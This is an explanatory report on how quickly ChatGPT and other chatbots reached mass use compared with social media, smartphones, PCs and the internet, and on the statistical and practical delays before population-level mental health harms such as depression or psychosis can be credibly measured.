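# Deployment speed and the lag before population-level harms become visible

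## What a population-level harm is and how one is established

A population-level harm is an increase in how common or severe a problem is across a whole population. It may not be visible in any single case. Suppose 300 million people use a product that raises the share of them with depression from 25 percent to 27 percent. Six million more people are then depressed, but none of them can tell whether they are among those six million or the 75 million who would have been depressed anyway. The product's engineers see no malfunction, because it works as designed. A doctor with a hundred users among her patients should expect 27 cases instead of 25, but chance alone moves a count like that by about four in either direction.

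These figures are realistic. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, estimated a rise of two percentage points from a base of 25 percent after Facebook arrived at US colleges, but they could not distinguish the average change in diagnoses, therapy and antidepressant use from zero. Their estimate appeared eighteen years after Facebook's launch. The detection lag is the time from mass use of a technology (regular use by a stated share of a stated population) to the first credible estimate of its effect on a given outcome. Social media, smartphones and AI chatbots such as ChatGPT all reached a large part of the public before anyone could say with confidence how they affected mental health.

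### Injuries, malfunctions and trends

Showing that a product harmed one person takes different evidence from showing that it harmed a population. Molly Russell was 14 when she died by suicide in 2017, and a London coroner's inquest attributed her death to "depression and the negative effects of online content". Orben and Matias (2025) begin *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* with that finding because it contrasts with the state of research, in which scientists still debate whether and how digital technologies harm individuals and society. The coroner may be right however that debate ends. A product can gravely harm a few people while helping enough others to leave the average unchanged, or it can slightly worsen the average without any single case that a coroner could attribute to it.

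Collecting many cases does not establish a population-level harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) describes 185 accounts of mental health harm from users and people close to them, many involving delusional beliefs that a chatbot seemed to validate. The accounts are unverified and came from people who wanted to report harm, so the paper treats them as "preliminary signal detection", meaning a reason to look further. A rate of harm cannot be calculated from such a collection, and some of the hundreds of millions of users would have developed delusions even without chatbots.

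A visible malfunction also differs from a population-level harm because it is an event in the product, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user, that anyone reading the transcript would recognize as a failure. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) sets out how to count such events. For example, it proposes monitoring how many conversations a year with US users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm include the system encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them. A company can use that number to repair its product, but the number could fall to zero while depression rose, if polite conversations with the chatbot replaced evenings with friends. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) similarly argues that current evaluation standards are better suited to acute failures than to harm that accumulates. By the time a user sets off a crisis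 response, the paper argues, long use may already have deepened reliance on the chatbot or displaced other support. This is a plausible account of how harm could build up, but measurement is needed to establish how often it does.

The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83 percent between 2008 and 2018, according to survey figures that Braghieri and colleagues cite. A change that large is a population-level change, but the figure alone does not show that any particular product caused it. Braghieri and colleagues think social media played a part, but they still describe the ultimate causes as "largely unknown". A recession and the smartphone arrived in roughly the same years, and nobody can tell from the trend alone how much of the rise is due to each possible cause.

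### Ruling out the rival explanations

Suppose a survey shows that heavy users of a chatbot are more depressed than light users. The chatbot may be harming them, or the link may be due to confounding, in which a third factor drives both the use and the depression. For example, people who lose their jobs have more time to spend with a chatbot and more reason to feel low, so their use and depression would both rise even if the chatbot had no effect.

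A further possibility is reverse causation, where the outcome drives the use: someone who lies awake worrying opens the chatbot at three in the morning for company. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the research on young people and social media and concluded that low mood probably does prompt more use. They point out that the association in observational studies gets weaker once researchers account for how the young people felt at the start. Reverse causation would produce just that pattern. (So, to some extent, would real harm, since the adjustment also removes any damage that use had done before the first survey.)

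A randomised trial deals with both problems by assigning people or groups to conditions at random, so that, apart from the condition, they differ only by chance. For example, researchers could toss a coin for each of 2,000 volunteers and ask those who get heads to stay off the product for four weeks. People who are unemployed or sleep badly would be split about equally between the two groups, as would people with any trait that nobody thought to measure. If the groups then differed in mood by more than chance would produce, the four weeks off would be the likely reason.

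This reasoning holds only if people do not drop out of one group for different reasons than out of the other, and if one person's assignment does not affect another person's outcome. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that social media routinely violate the second condition. A teenager who leaves a platform for a trial still has friends on it, and her mood depends partly on what they do. This is an example of spillover, which is the effect of one person's use on people who do not use the product or who are in the comparison group. In a Facebook experiment that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe, some US users could announce that they had voted and see how many others had. The direct effect was about 60,000 extra votes. Another 280,000 came through those users' friends, so a study of the direct effect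 alone would have missed more than four fifths of the total.

Where a trial is impossible, researchers look for a natural experiment, a comparison made possible by an event outside their control. For example, comparing employed and unemployed people may not show how job loss affects depression, because depressed people may be more likely to lose their jobs. A factory closure avoids this problem because workers lose their jobs whether or not they were already depressed. For a new technology, the useful event is often its arrival in some places before others. Suppose the share of distressed students rises from 25 to 28 percent at a college that has just received a product, and over the same months from 25 to 26 percent at a college still waiting for it. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or two percentage points. This assumes that distress would otherwise have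 changed by the same amount at both colleges, which would be false if, for instance, the product went first to colleges where students' mood was already getting worse. The estimate also has the advantage of including spillover among students, because the whole college receives the product together.

Both kinds of study usually report their results in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of scores between people. If scores on a depression questionnaire average 6 points with an SD of 5, an effect of 0.1 SD is half a point. Hardly anyone would notice that change in themselves. Its effect on a population depends on how many people score close to the cutoff between ordinary low mood and depression. If scores follow a bell curve and 25 percent of people are above the cutoff, the cutoff is 0.674 SD above the average. If everyone's score worsens by d SD, the share above the cutoff becomes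 1 − Φ(0.674 − d), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. When d is 0.06, that share is about 27 percent. A shift of 0.06 SD, far too small for a person or a doctor to perceive, is therefore enough to produce the six million extra cases in the opening example.

Braghieri and colleagues estimate that Facebook's arrival raised their overall index of poor mental health by 0.085 SD. They compare this with the effect of losing one's job, which by their figures is a little under 0.4 SD.

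In this report, a credible estimate has a stated margin of error and comes from a study design that can rule out the main rival explanations. The 0.085 SD estimate has a standard error of 0.033, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.15, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly double the estimate. A precise estimate of zero, or of a benefit, ends the detection lag just as an estimate of harm does. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that trials and observational studies are both only as reliable as their assumptions, and that confidence should grow when designs with different assumptions produce similar results.

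### The argument in four premises

The case for building this kind of measurement into the release of AI models has four premises:

1. Chatbots reached mass use faster than earlier technologies.
2. The time needed for credible evidence has not shrunk to match.
3. The possible effects are large enough to matter.
4. The way a company releases a model can produce the missing evidence sooner.

The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares that time with Facebook's eight and a half years, counting each from launch. Fast adoption exposes more people and also shortens the period when some people have a product and similar people do not, which is when comparisons are easiest.

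The pace of research is harder to determine. In a University of Cambridge summary of the Orben and Matias paper, Matias says technology products change daily or weekly, and a study can be out of date before researchers finish it. In *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation*, Masiello (2025), whose firm advises AI companies, was struck by how little scientists agree on about social media after twenty years. She is more hopeful about research on chatbots. One person's social media data include a lot of other people's, whereas a chat log mostly concerns the user who donates it. Researchers can also build a chatbot for a study without having to recruit all of the participants' friends. If she is right, chatbot research could avoid some of the delay that slowed social media research, even if the companies change nothing.

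Whether an effect is large enough to matter depends partly on how many people use the product. If a product with 300 million users raises the rate of depression among them by two percentage points, each year of delay results in six million more person-years of depression, provided that someone would have acted on the evidence and that the action would have worked. If the product instead lowers the rate by two points, restricting it by mistake results in the same amount of additional depression each year. The possibility of benefit deserves consideration because Mansfield and colleagues cite smaller studies in which social media supported the well-being of LGBTQ young people.

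Facebook opened to one group of colleges after another between February 2004 and September 2006, which unintentionally created the comparison that Braghieri and colleagues later used. An AI company could create such comparisons on purpose. In a staged rollout, it releases a model to successive groups instead of to everyone at once. With a holdout group, it withholds a change from randomly chosen users for a long period and compares them with users who receive it. In pre-registered monitoring, it tracks outcomes after release under a plan published beforehand, which fixes the measures, the alarm thresholds and the response.

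### The other reading of a long wait

Evidence of harm may also be slow to appear because there is no large effect to find. Large effects tend to show up early, even in crude studies, so two decades of small and inconsistent findings on social media are some evidence against one. Mansfield and colleagues lean toward this view, citing a US National Academies consensus report which found that the published literature does not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. They also cite research in which the link between adolescents' well-being and their use of social media and smartphones grew no stronger between 2005 and 2017. Masiello quotes a stronger statement from the American Academy of Pediatrics, that "there is not a population-level clinically significant effect".

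The two bodies make different claims. The National Academies report a lack of support for an effect, which could be because the studies were weak. The Academy of Pediatrics denies the effect, which requires estimates precise enough to rule out any effect large enough to matter. "Clinically significant" is also a standard from the care of individual patients, and a shift of 0.06 SD would not meet it in any one patient.

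Bak-Coleman and colleagues reply that many null results from trials may be artefacts, because most trials take the product away from people who have used it for years. Long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, would lose almost no fluency if they stopped for a week, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. A field experiment on X gives this argument some support, because political opinions shifted among users who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one, but not among those who switched the other way. Spillover also makes the two groups in a trial more alike than they should be. Together, these problems would generally be expected to bias results towards zero, although Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that overestimates can happen too.

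This reply weakens the null results but supplies no evidence of harm. A trial that cannot detect a harm may also miss a benefit. For depression, at least one comparison counts against a large bias. Braghieri and colleagues estimated the effect of Facebook's arrival in whole colleges on severe depression at 0.07 SD. An earlier experiment by Allcott and others, which paid individuals to deactivate Facebook, found an effect of 0.09 SD on feeling depressed. If trials on individuals badly understated the effect on a community, the college figure should be much larger than the individual one. Braghieri and colleagues warn that the studies differ in period, population and method, so the agreement may be partly coincidence. Taken at face value, it suggests an effect that is small for any one user but adds up to a great many cases across a country. A study needs a very large number of participants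 to distinguish an effect of that size from zero.

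## How fast social media, smartphones and chatbots reached mass use

Chatbots spread faster than most of the technologies people compare them with. How much faster depends on the starting date, the share of people that counts as mass use, and the population. Facebook's climb to a billion users shows how much the starting date alone can change the figure. The News in Data gives eight and a half years, counting from February 2004, when only Harvard students could join. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), an AFP story, gives six years. The story gives no dates, but counting from September 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public, produces about the same figure.

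How quickly ChatGPT spread also depends on the threshold for counting someone as a user. In the surveys behind Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 18 percent of US adults had used ChatGPT at least once by 2023, about a year after its launch on November 30, 2022. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates weekly use by combining OpenAI's worldwide user counts with the US share of visits to the ChatGPT website. By this estimate, weekly use reached 10 percent of the US population just under two years after launch and 30 percent about six months later.

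Surveys suggest that the first of those dates is too late and the second too early. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) cites a YouGov poll from April 2024 in which 18 percent of US adults already used ChatGPT every week. Pew found in 2025 that only 34 percent of adults had ever used ChatGPT, so for 30 percent of Americans to be weekly users by mid-2025, nearly everyone who had tried it would have had to be using it every week.

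### Years to 40 percent of US adults

Bick and fellow economists come closest to a common measure. The US Census Bureau began asking Americans about computer use in 1984 and internet use in 2001. In August and November 2024, the economists put very similar questions about generative AI (software that produces text, images or audio on request) to about 10,000 people aged 18 to 64. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, 39 percent used generative AI, at work or elsewhere. The internet had reached 20 percent after two years, and personal computers (PCs) after three. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), which summarizes the August survey, the internet took about five years to reach a level similar to generative AI's, and PCs took about 12.

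People who answer online surveys may be unusually comfortable with technology, which would inflate the figure for generative AI, but the bias seems small. Pew, which recruits people by postal address and includes those without internet access, found that 27 percent of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024. Bick and colleagues found 29 percent later that year. The 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raises the overall figure for late 2024 from 39 to 45 percent, which still puts generative AI at about 40 percent within two years. The PC figure is less certain. It is counted from the release of the IBM PC in August 1981, but three popular home computers went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would give 16 years instead of 12.

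The early record for social media is less complete. Pew Research Center found that 5 percent of US adults used at least one platform in 2005 and half did by 2011. Pew began asking about Facebook only in 2012, according to The Verge's *More than a third of all US adults use Instagram now*, so its surveys miss Facebook's early growth. Pew's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025) reports that 71 percent of adults used Facebook by 2025. Instagram was at 35 percent in 2018, and the trade site Net Influencer gives Pew's later figures as 40 percent in 2021 and 50 percent in 2025.

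Smartphones took roughly four to five years to reach 40 percent of US adults, counting from the first iPhone in 2007. The time would be longer if counted from earlier smartphones such as the BlackBerry. This estimate does not come from Bick and colleagues, who did not cover smartphones.

| Technology | Counted from | Who counts as a user | Early share | Years to about 40% | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
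| Personal computer | August 1981 (IBM PC) | Users aged 18–64 | 20% after 3 years | 12 | Bick and colleagues; St. Louis Fed |
| Internet | April 1995 (commercial traffic) | Users of all ages | 20% after 2 years | 5 | Bick and colleagues; St. Louis Fed |
| Any social media | February 2004 (Facebook) | Adults on at least one platform | 5% in 2005 | 7 or less | Pew Research Center |
| Instagram | October 2010 | Adults who use it | 35% in 2018 | 10 | The Verge; Net Influencer |
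| ChatGPT alone | November 2022 | Adults who have ever used it | 18% in 2023 | 3 | Pew Research Center |
| Any generative AI | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | Users aged 18–64 | First survey in 2024 | 2 | Bick and colleagues |

Users are easiest to compare with similar non-users when a technology is midway through its adoption. PCs took about nine years to go from 20 to 40 percent adoption, and the internet took about three. ChatGPT went from 18 percent in 2023 to 34 percent in 2025 and 44 percent in February 2026, so it took two to three years, only slightly less than the internet. But someone who doesn't use ChatGPT may well use Gemini, Google's chatbot, and would then be a poor comparison. Generative AI as a whole had already reached about 40 percent when Bick and colleagues ran their first full survey, so their data cannot show how long it took to get there from 20 percent.

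### The 100 million estimate and Pokémon GO

The best-known figure for ChatGPT's growth is 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch. Chow (2023), in *How ChatGPT Managed to Grow Faster Than TikTok or Instagram*, attributes the figure to Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic, and compares the two months with nine months for TikTok and two and a half years for Instagram. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year*, quotes OpenAI as having 200 million weekly users in August 2024, twice as many as in November 2023. OpenAI's count of 100 million weekly users therefore came about ten months after Similarweb's estimate of 100 million monthly users. Both can be right if many of the January visitors used ChatGPT only once or twice out of curiosity, but then the January figure is a poor measure of regular use.

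News reports presented the estimate as a record. AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* traces this claim to an analyst at the bank UBS, who had said only that "we cannot remember an app scaling at this pace". Pokémon GO, a mobile game from 2016, grew substantially faster. Growth in the number of internet users does not explain the difference, since that number less than doubled between 2016 and 2022 and the increase would have favored ChatGPT. Epoch AI adds Threads, Meta's rival to X, as another likely counterexample, and notes that the Pokémon GO figure counts downloads, not monthly users. The game also had months of publicity before its release, while AI Impacts found no news articles about ChatGPT from before its launch.

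So ChatGPT did not set the record, but this matters little for the comparison with Facebook or the internet, which rests on years of growth rather than the first few weeks. OpenAI announced at the start of August 2025 that ChatGPT was about to reach 700 million weekly users, up from 500 million at the end of March, as VentureBeat reported. Beebom's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, That’s 9% of World Population* gives the share as 9%. That would be somewhat over a tenth of the world's adults if each account belonged to a different adult. By December 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg.

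TikTok is a harder comparison for ChatGPT than Pokémon GO. In figures that The News in Data collected, TikTok had more users than ChatGPT at the same age for about two and a half years, but ChatGPT reached a billion sooner, in 44 months against TikTok's 49. The count favors TikTok because it covers monthly users and includes people who came from Musical.ly, an app that merged into TikTok in 2018. Chatbots have a large lead over Facebook and Instagram and a much smaller one over TikTok, the fastest social app.

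### Use in 2026

In the newest surveys, between about half and two thirds of US adults use generative AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a quarterly series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, shows that use among people aged 18 to 64 rose from 44.6 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found a lower share in Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, about half of whom used chatbots. Age accounts for part of the difference, since Pew includes people aged 65 and over, about three quarters of whom never use a chatbot.

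Edison Research at SSRS (2026), which surveys about 1,000 adults at a time, has the highest figures. PPC Land (2026) reports that weekly use rose from 52 percent in February 2026 to 65 percent in May. A 13-point jump in samples of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the series by Bick and colleagues rose by only four points between the first and second quarters. Edison's February figure for weekly use is also higher than Pew's figure for any use at all in the same month. The two surveys probably differ in what they count as using AI.

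Pew surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025 and found that 64 percent had used a chatbot and 28 percent used one daily, according to iHeart's *Nearly 3 In 10 Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots Every Day* (2025). Pew Research Center (2026) found that more than half had used one to search for information or get help with schoolwork.

### Low cost and light use

Price explains part of the speed. Early PC owners had to buy expensive hardware, and early internet users needed a modem and a subscription, whereas anyone with a phone or computer could open ChatGPT for free. The figures from Bick and colleagues fit this explanation. At work, where the employer usually pays for equipment, 27 percent of workers used generative AI after two years and 25 percent used PCs after three, but outside work the figures were 34 percent and 5 percent.

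Price cannot be the whole explanation, because Instagram was also free and also ran on devices that people already owned, yet it took about ten years to reach 40 percent of US adults. Epoch AI also compared ChatGPT with a century of household technologies, whose adoption times have generally been getting shorter. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70 percent of US households. Continuing the trend to 2022 would predict about eight years to reach 10 percent, and ChatGPT needed less than two. (The historical data count households and the ChatGPT figure counts people, so the comparison is loose.)

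A product's effect on its users does not depend on why they adopted it quickly. If existing devices helped earlier products spread, that is a reason to expect the next one to spread quickly too. Meta AI, which Meta built into WhatsApp and Instagram, reached a billion monthly users in 20 months by the company's own count. Such counts may be too high. In May 2026, Google reported 900 million monthly users for Gemini, while the analytics company Sensor Tower estimated 662 million.

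A more serious objection is that people can try a chatbot without depending on it. Gottfried and colleagues found that about a quarter of US adults use chatbots daily and 4 percent almost constantly. By comparison, about 52 percent use Facebook every day, according to Pew data in MarketingProfs, although Facebook has had two decades to become a habit. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts daily use lower, at about a quarter of users, or roughly 15 percent of working-age adults. Among people who used generative AI for work in 2024, 21 percent spent less than 15 minutes on it on the days they used it, and 32 percent spent an hour or more.

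Light use makes an effect harder to detect. Suppose chatbots worsen mood by 0.1 SD, but only in people who use them daily. If half of all users are daily users, as in Pew's data, the average effect among users is 0.05 SD, and a study would need four times as many participants to estimate it with the same relative precision as if all users were daily users. If a quarter are daily users, it would need sixteen times as many.

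### Three speeds

User counts show when more people start using chatbots, but they miss the increase in exposure that can come from each person using them more or from the company replacing the product that people already use.

The evidence on use per person is mixed. In polls for NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of US adults who used AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14 percent in April 2025 to 21 percent that November. But the share who never used it fell from 51 to 38 percent, and that growth in the number of users would account for about half of the rise in daily use even if users' habits had not changed. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of text OpenAI's systems handled per user grew by up to 20 times between late 2023 and late 2024, though longer answers may account for some of that. Ipsos' *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America*, by contrast,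 reports that frequent use among people familiar with AI tools has been flat since November 2025.

There is some reason to expect each worker's use of generative AI to keep growing. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers use generative AI, but the share exceeds 70 percent in only one out of six. Experienced users apply it to more tasks, perhaps because learning to use it takes a one-time effort that helps with many later tasks. If the same holds in private life, exposure will keep rising after the number of users levels off. A study that finds no effect among today's light users may then not hold for the same people three years later.

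Replacing a model can be much faster than either. ChatGPT's models run on OpenAI's servers, so the company can change the model without anyone buying or installing anything. A new version can reach every existing user within days, as OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o showed. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, an audience it took four years to gather. Most of them have little say in which model they get. By Epoch AI's figures, only about 5 percent of users had a paid subscription in April 2025, and the rest mainly used whichever models OpenAI offered for free. Software developers who pay for direct access can stay on an older model, but even they moved almost all their use of Anthropic's models to the newest one within two months.

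Phones have no close equivalent to a chatbot model update that reaches all users at once. People buy new phones at different times over several years, and old phones go on working much as before, so researchers can compare owners of old and new ones. Phone software changes faster, but Epoch AI notes that it took about five weeks for half of eligible iPhones to move from iOS 17 to iOS 18, and about five months for 70 percent to do so. Social media feeds are a better precedent because a platform can change its ranking for everyone overnight. However, a new ranking mostly rearranges what other people have posted, while a new chatbot model can change the tone and content of every reply.

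When a company replaces a chatbot's model during a study, it also becomes unclear which model's effects the study has measured. A one-year study of ChatGPT that began in July 2025 would have started before OpenAI released GPT-5 and ended after it released GPT-5.6. Its single estimate would average the effects of several models.

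## What the detection lag is made of

The detection lag consists of four delays. The harm has to develop, it has to affect enough people for anyone to estimate it, researchers have to get data and money, and they have to run and publish the study. A fifth delay often follows, because experts can disagree for years after the first credible estimate, and governments may wait for them to agree.

The delays can overlap. Researchers who have their data, money and study plan ready when a product launches can take measurements while the harm is still developing. The shortest possible lag is then the time the harm takes to develop plus the time to analyze and report the last measurements.

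### Waiting for a harm to develop

Some effects appear within weeks. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid people to stay off one of the two platforms for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, while a control group stayed off for only the first week. By the end, people who had stayed off Facebook for all six weeks reported slightly better mood (0.060 SD) than the control group. Lung cancer, by contrast, appears decades after people start smoking. A chatbot could have both fast and slow effects. It might cheer up a lonely teenager this month and leave him with fewer friends at 25, or with more if he used it to practice conversation.

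For severe illness, the lag includes further steps. Myran, Pugliese and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in Incident Schizophrenia Diagnoses Associated With Cannabis Use Disorder*, studied Ontario as Canada loosened its cannabis laws. Legalization can show up in the figures only after it increases cannabis use, the extra use causes psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, such as delusions), and the people affected get a diagnosis. Myran and colleagues expect this to take several years. Earlier studies found no significant increase in psychotic disorders, but they covered the period immediately after legalization and were too small to detect a change in such a rare outcome.

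No study design can make a harm develop faster. Researchers can look for an earlier sign, such as lost sleep or fewer evenings with friends, but this helps only if the sign reliably predicts the harm.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to two groups of n people each and compare their average mood. Chance alone makes the averages differ, typically by √(2/n) SD, which is the standard error of the comparison. By convention, researchers set the bar for a significant result at 1.96 standard errors, so that only 5 percent of studies would find an effect if there were none. They also usually want 80 percent power, meaning that a study would detect a real effect four times out of five. For that, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the bar, or 2.8 in total. Solving for n gives the standard formula, which Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues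 (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, set out for two groups of equal size:

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect in SD. Detecting the 0.085 SD effect that Braghieri and colleagues estimated for Facebook's arrival at colleges takes about 2,200 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.06 SD takes about 4,400. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed because d is squared.

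Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by measuring everyone's mood before the study starts. If the scores at the start and end have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first score cuts the number needed by about half. Researchers have to take this first measurement before people start using the product.

Dropout increases the number of people a study must recruit. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, and reached only 439 of them again about a year later. At that rate, a study that needs 4,400 people per group at the end would have to recruit almost 12,000 per group at the start. Dropout can also bias the results if people who feel worse are more likely to drop out, and recruiting more people would not remove that bias. The researchers used a statistical correction for this, but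 such corrections depend on assumptions about why people left.

Assigning whole cities instead of individuals captures spillover among people in the same city, but it requires more participants. People in the same city share an economy, a school system and local news, so surveying a thousand of them provides less information than surveying a thousand people from all over the country. Naqvi and colleagues give the multiplier for the sample size as 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of people surveyed per city and ICC is the share of the variation in scores that lies between cities. If researchers survey 1,000 people in each city and the ICC is only 0.01, the multiplier is about 11, so each group needs about 48,000 people across 48 cities instead of 4,400 people.

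These calculations also assume that researchers test the result once. Checking repeatedly as data arrive produces more false alarms unless the bar is higher.

### Rare outcomes

Psychosis is much rarer than low mood. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined studies from many countries and estimated 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 22.0 to 31.7. Suppose the normal rate is 25 per 100,000 and a chatbot raises it by 20 percent, to 30. The formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂, is:

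n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.00025 and p₂ = 0.0003, each group needs about 1.7 million people for a year. A group that size would have about 425 new cases without the chatbot and 510 with it. Chance typically shifts the difference between two such counts by about 31. The 85 extra cases are about 2.8 times that, which is the ratio required for 80 percent power.

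The two groups together would have 3.4 million people, almost a hundred times as many as the 35,000 in the two experiments by Allcott and colleagues, which were the largest of their kind. No academic team could recruit that many, but it would be about 0.3 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI can see what people type, but not whether a doctor has diagnosed them with psychosis. In Ontario, Myran and colleagues used linked health records, which include diagnoses, for 13.6 million people over 17 years. But such records do not normally show who uses a chatbot.

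The required group size also depends on what counts as a case. In Ontario's records, schizophrenia alone had a rate of about 53 per 100,000 a year, which would reduce the requirement to about 800,000 people per group. More generally, Jongsma and colleagues found that studies using population registers report higher rates than studies that count people when they first contact a service. But a higher count helps only if the cases are real. When doctors checked Ontario's method against medical records, they found that it had classified many people without schizophrenia as having it. A chatbot that increased real cases would not increase these errors in the same way, so the errors would make its effect look smaller.

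A large user base can shorten the detection lag. If the risk is constant over time, 1.7 million people followed for one year produce about as many cases as 170,000 followed for ten. But if the harm takes three years to develop, following a billion people for one year will not reveal it.

Small tests before release provide little reassurance about outcomes this rare. *Missing data as data* describes the rule of three, under which zero cases among n people are compatible with any rate up to about 3/n. If a company gave a chatbot to 10,000 testers for a year and none developed psychosis, the true rate could still be as high as 30 per 100,000, the raised rate in the example.

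### Dilution

National statistics are even less sensitive when only some people use the product. Suppose a tenth of the population uses the chatbot, and their rate of psychosis rises from 25 to 30 per 100,000. The national rate becomes 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 30 = 25.5, an increase of 2 percent instead of 20. Detecting that difference between two populations would take about 160 million people in each.

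| Outcome | Change to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Mood or symptom score | 0.4 SD, about the effect of losing a job | 100 |
| Mood or symptom score | 0.085 SD | 2,200 |
| Mood or symptom score | 0.06 SD | 4,400 |
| Share of people with depression | 25% to 27% | 7,500 |
| New cases of psychosis in a year | 25 to 30 per 100,000 | 1.7 million |
| New cases of psychosis in a year | 25 to 25.5 per 100,000 | 160 million |

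The rows for 0.06 SD and for depression describe the same shift in mood. Counting people above a cutoff requires more participants because the count leaves out how far each person is from the cutoff.

In a country of 100 million people, the 2 percent increase would mean 500 extra cases on top of 25,000. Chance typically moves the difference between two years' counts by about 220, so the increase might just be detectable if nothing else changed. But HealthDay's *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts* (2026) reports that the rate of new psychotic disorders among people aged 14 to 20 in Ontario rose by 60 percent between 1997 and 2023, an average of 1.8 percent a year. The chatbot's whole effect would look like about one more year of that trend.

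Data on cannabis and schizophrenia in Ontario show how hard a flat national rate is to interpret. Myran and colleagues estimated that the share of new schizophrenia cases associated with cannabis use disorder, defined as use that led to hospital care, rose from 3.7 percent before legalization to 10.3 percent after it. If cannabis had caused those cases and nothing else had changed, the overall rate of new cases would have risen from 53.5 to about 57 per 100,000, but the rate after legalization was 53.3.

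Myran and colleagues offer several explanations. Doctors may have become less willing to diagnose schizophrenia in people who use drugs, which would fit a 60 percent rise in diagnoses of unspecified psychosis. Hospitals may have become better at recording cannabis use. Or cannabis may cause only a few of the cases associated with it. The rate also rose among young adults and fell among older people, and these changes cancelled out in the total. So neither a flat national rate nor a growing number of patients who used a product is strong evidence about whether the product causes illness. If half the population uses chatbots, about half of new patients will be users even if chatbots have no effect.

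### Telling no effect from too few people

A study usually finds "no significant effect" when a product is harmless, but also when the study is too small to detect the harm. Halsey (2025) notes in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that around half of scientific papers wrongly treat such a result as showing that there is no effect.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. With about 90 people per group and no adjustment for how people felt at the start, such a trial can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or larger. If its estimate were zero, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from −0.29 to +0.29 SD. That range includes a harm or benefit more than three times the Facebook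 estimate of 0.085 SD.

A trial with 20,000 people per group could also find an effect of exactly zero, but its confidence interval would run only from −0.02 to +0.02 SD. Neither trial would find a significant effect, yet the second would rule out anything close to the Facebook estimate.

Before the study, researchers decide how large an effect must be to matter. Suppose they choose 0.06 SD, the shift that raises depression from 25 to 27 percent. If the whole confidence interval lies between −0.06 and +0.06, they can conclude that any effect is smaller than that. If it includes both zero and 0.06, the study is inconclusive. An interval from 0.01 to 0.04 would show an effect that is real but below the threshold. Halsey recommends a 90 percent interval for this test. If the true effect is zero, each group needs about 4,800 people for an 80 percent chance that the interval falls within the range,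 slightly more than the 4,400 needed to detect an effect of 0.06 SD. So a company that wants to show its product has no effect of this size needs a study at least as large as one designed to detect a harm of that size.

### If everyone adopted a product overnight

Adding participants to a study cannot help if there is nobody left to compare them with. Suppose everyone in a country starts using the same chatbot on the same night, and it eventually raises the share of people with depression from 25 to 27 percent. Researchers could not compare users with non-users. They also could not compare towns that got the chatbot early with towns that got it late, the comparison Braghieri and colleagues made between colleges.

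Researchers can still compare heavy users of a chatbot with light users, but confounding could explain any difference. They can also pay randomly chosen people to stop using it, but if the chatbot makes people depressed because their friends go out less, those who quit will still be affected by friends who haven't.

The remaining option is to compare the country before and after. This works well if the effect is immediate, because a two-point jump in depression within a week would be hard to blame on a slow trend. It would also be easier to see than the same rise spread over years of gradual adoption. But if the effect builds up over three years, it adds only about 0.7 points a year. The number of young Americans reporting a major depressive episode grew by about 6 percent a year in the decade to 2018. On a base of 25 percent, that growth rate adds 1.5 points a year, more than twice as much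 as the chatbot.

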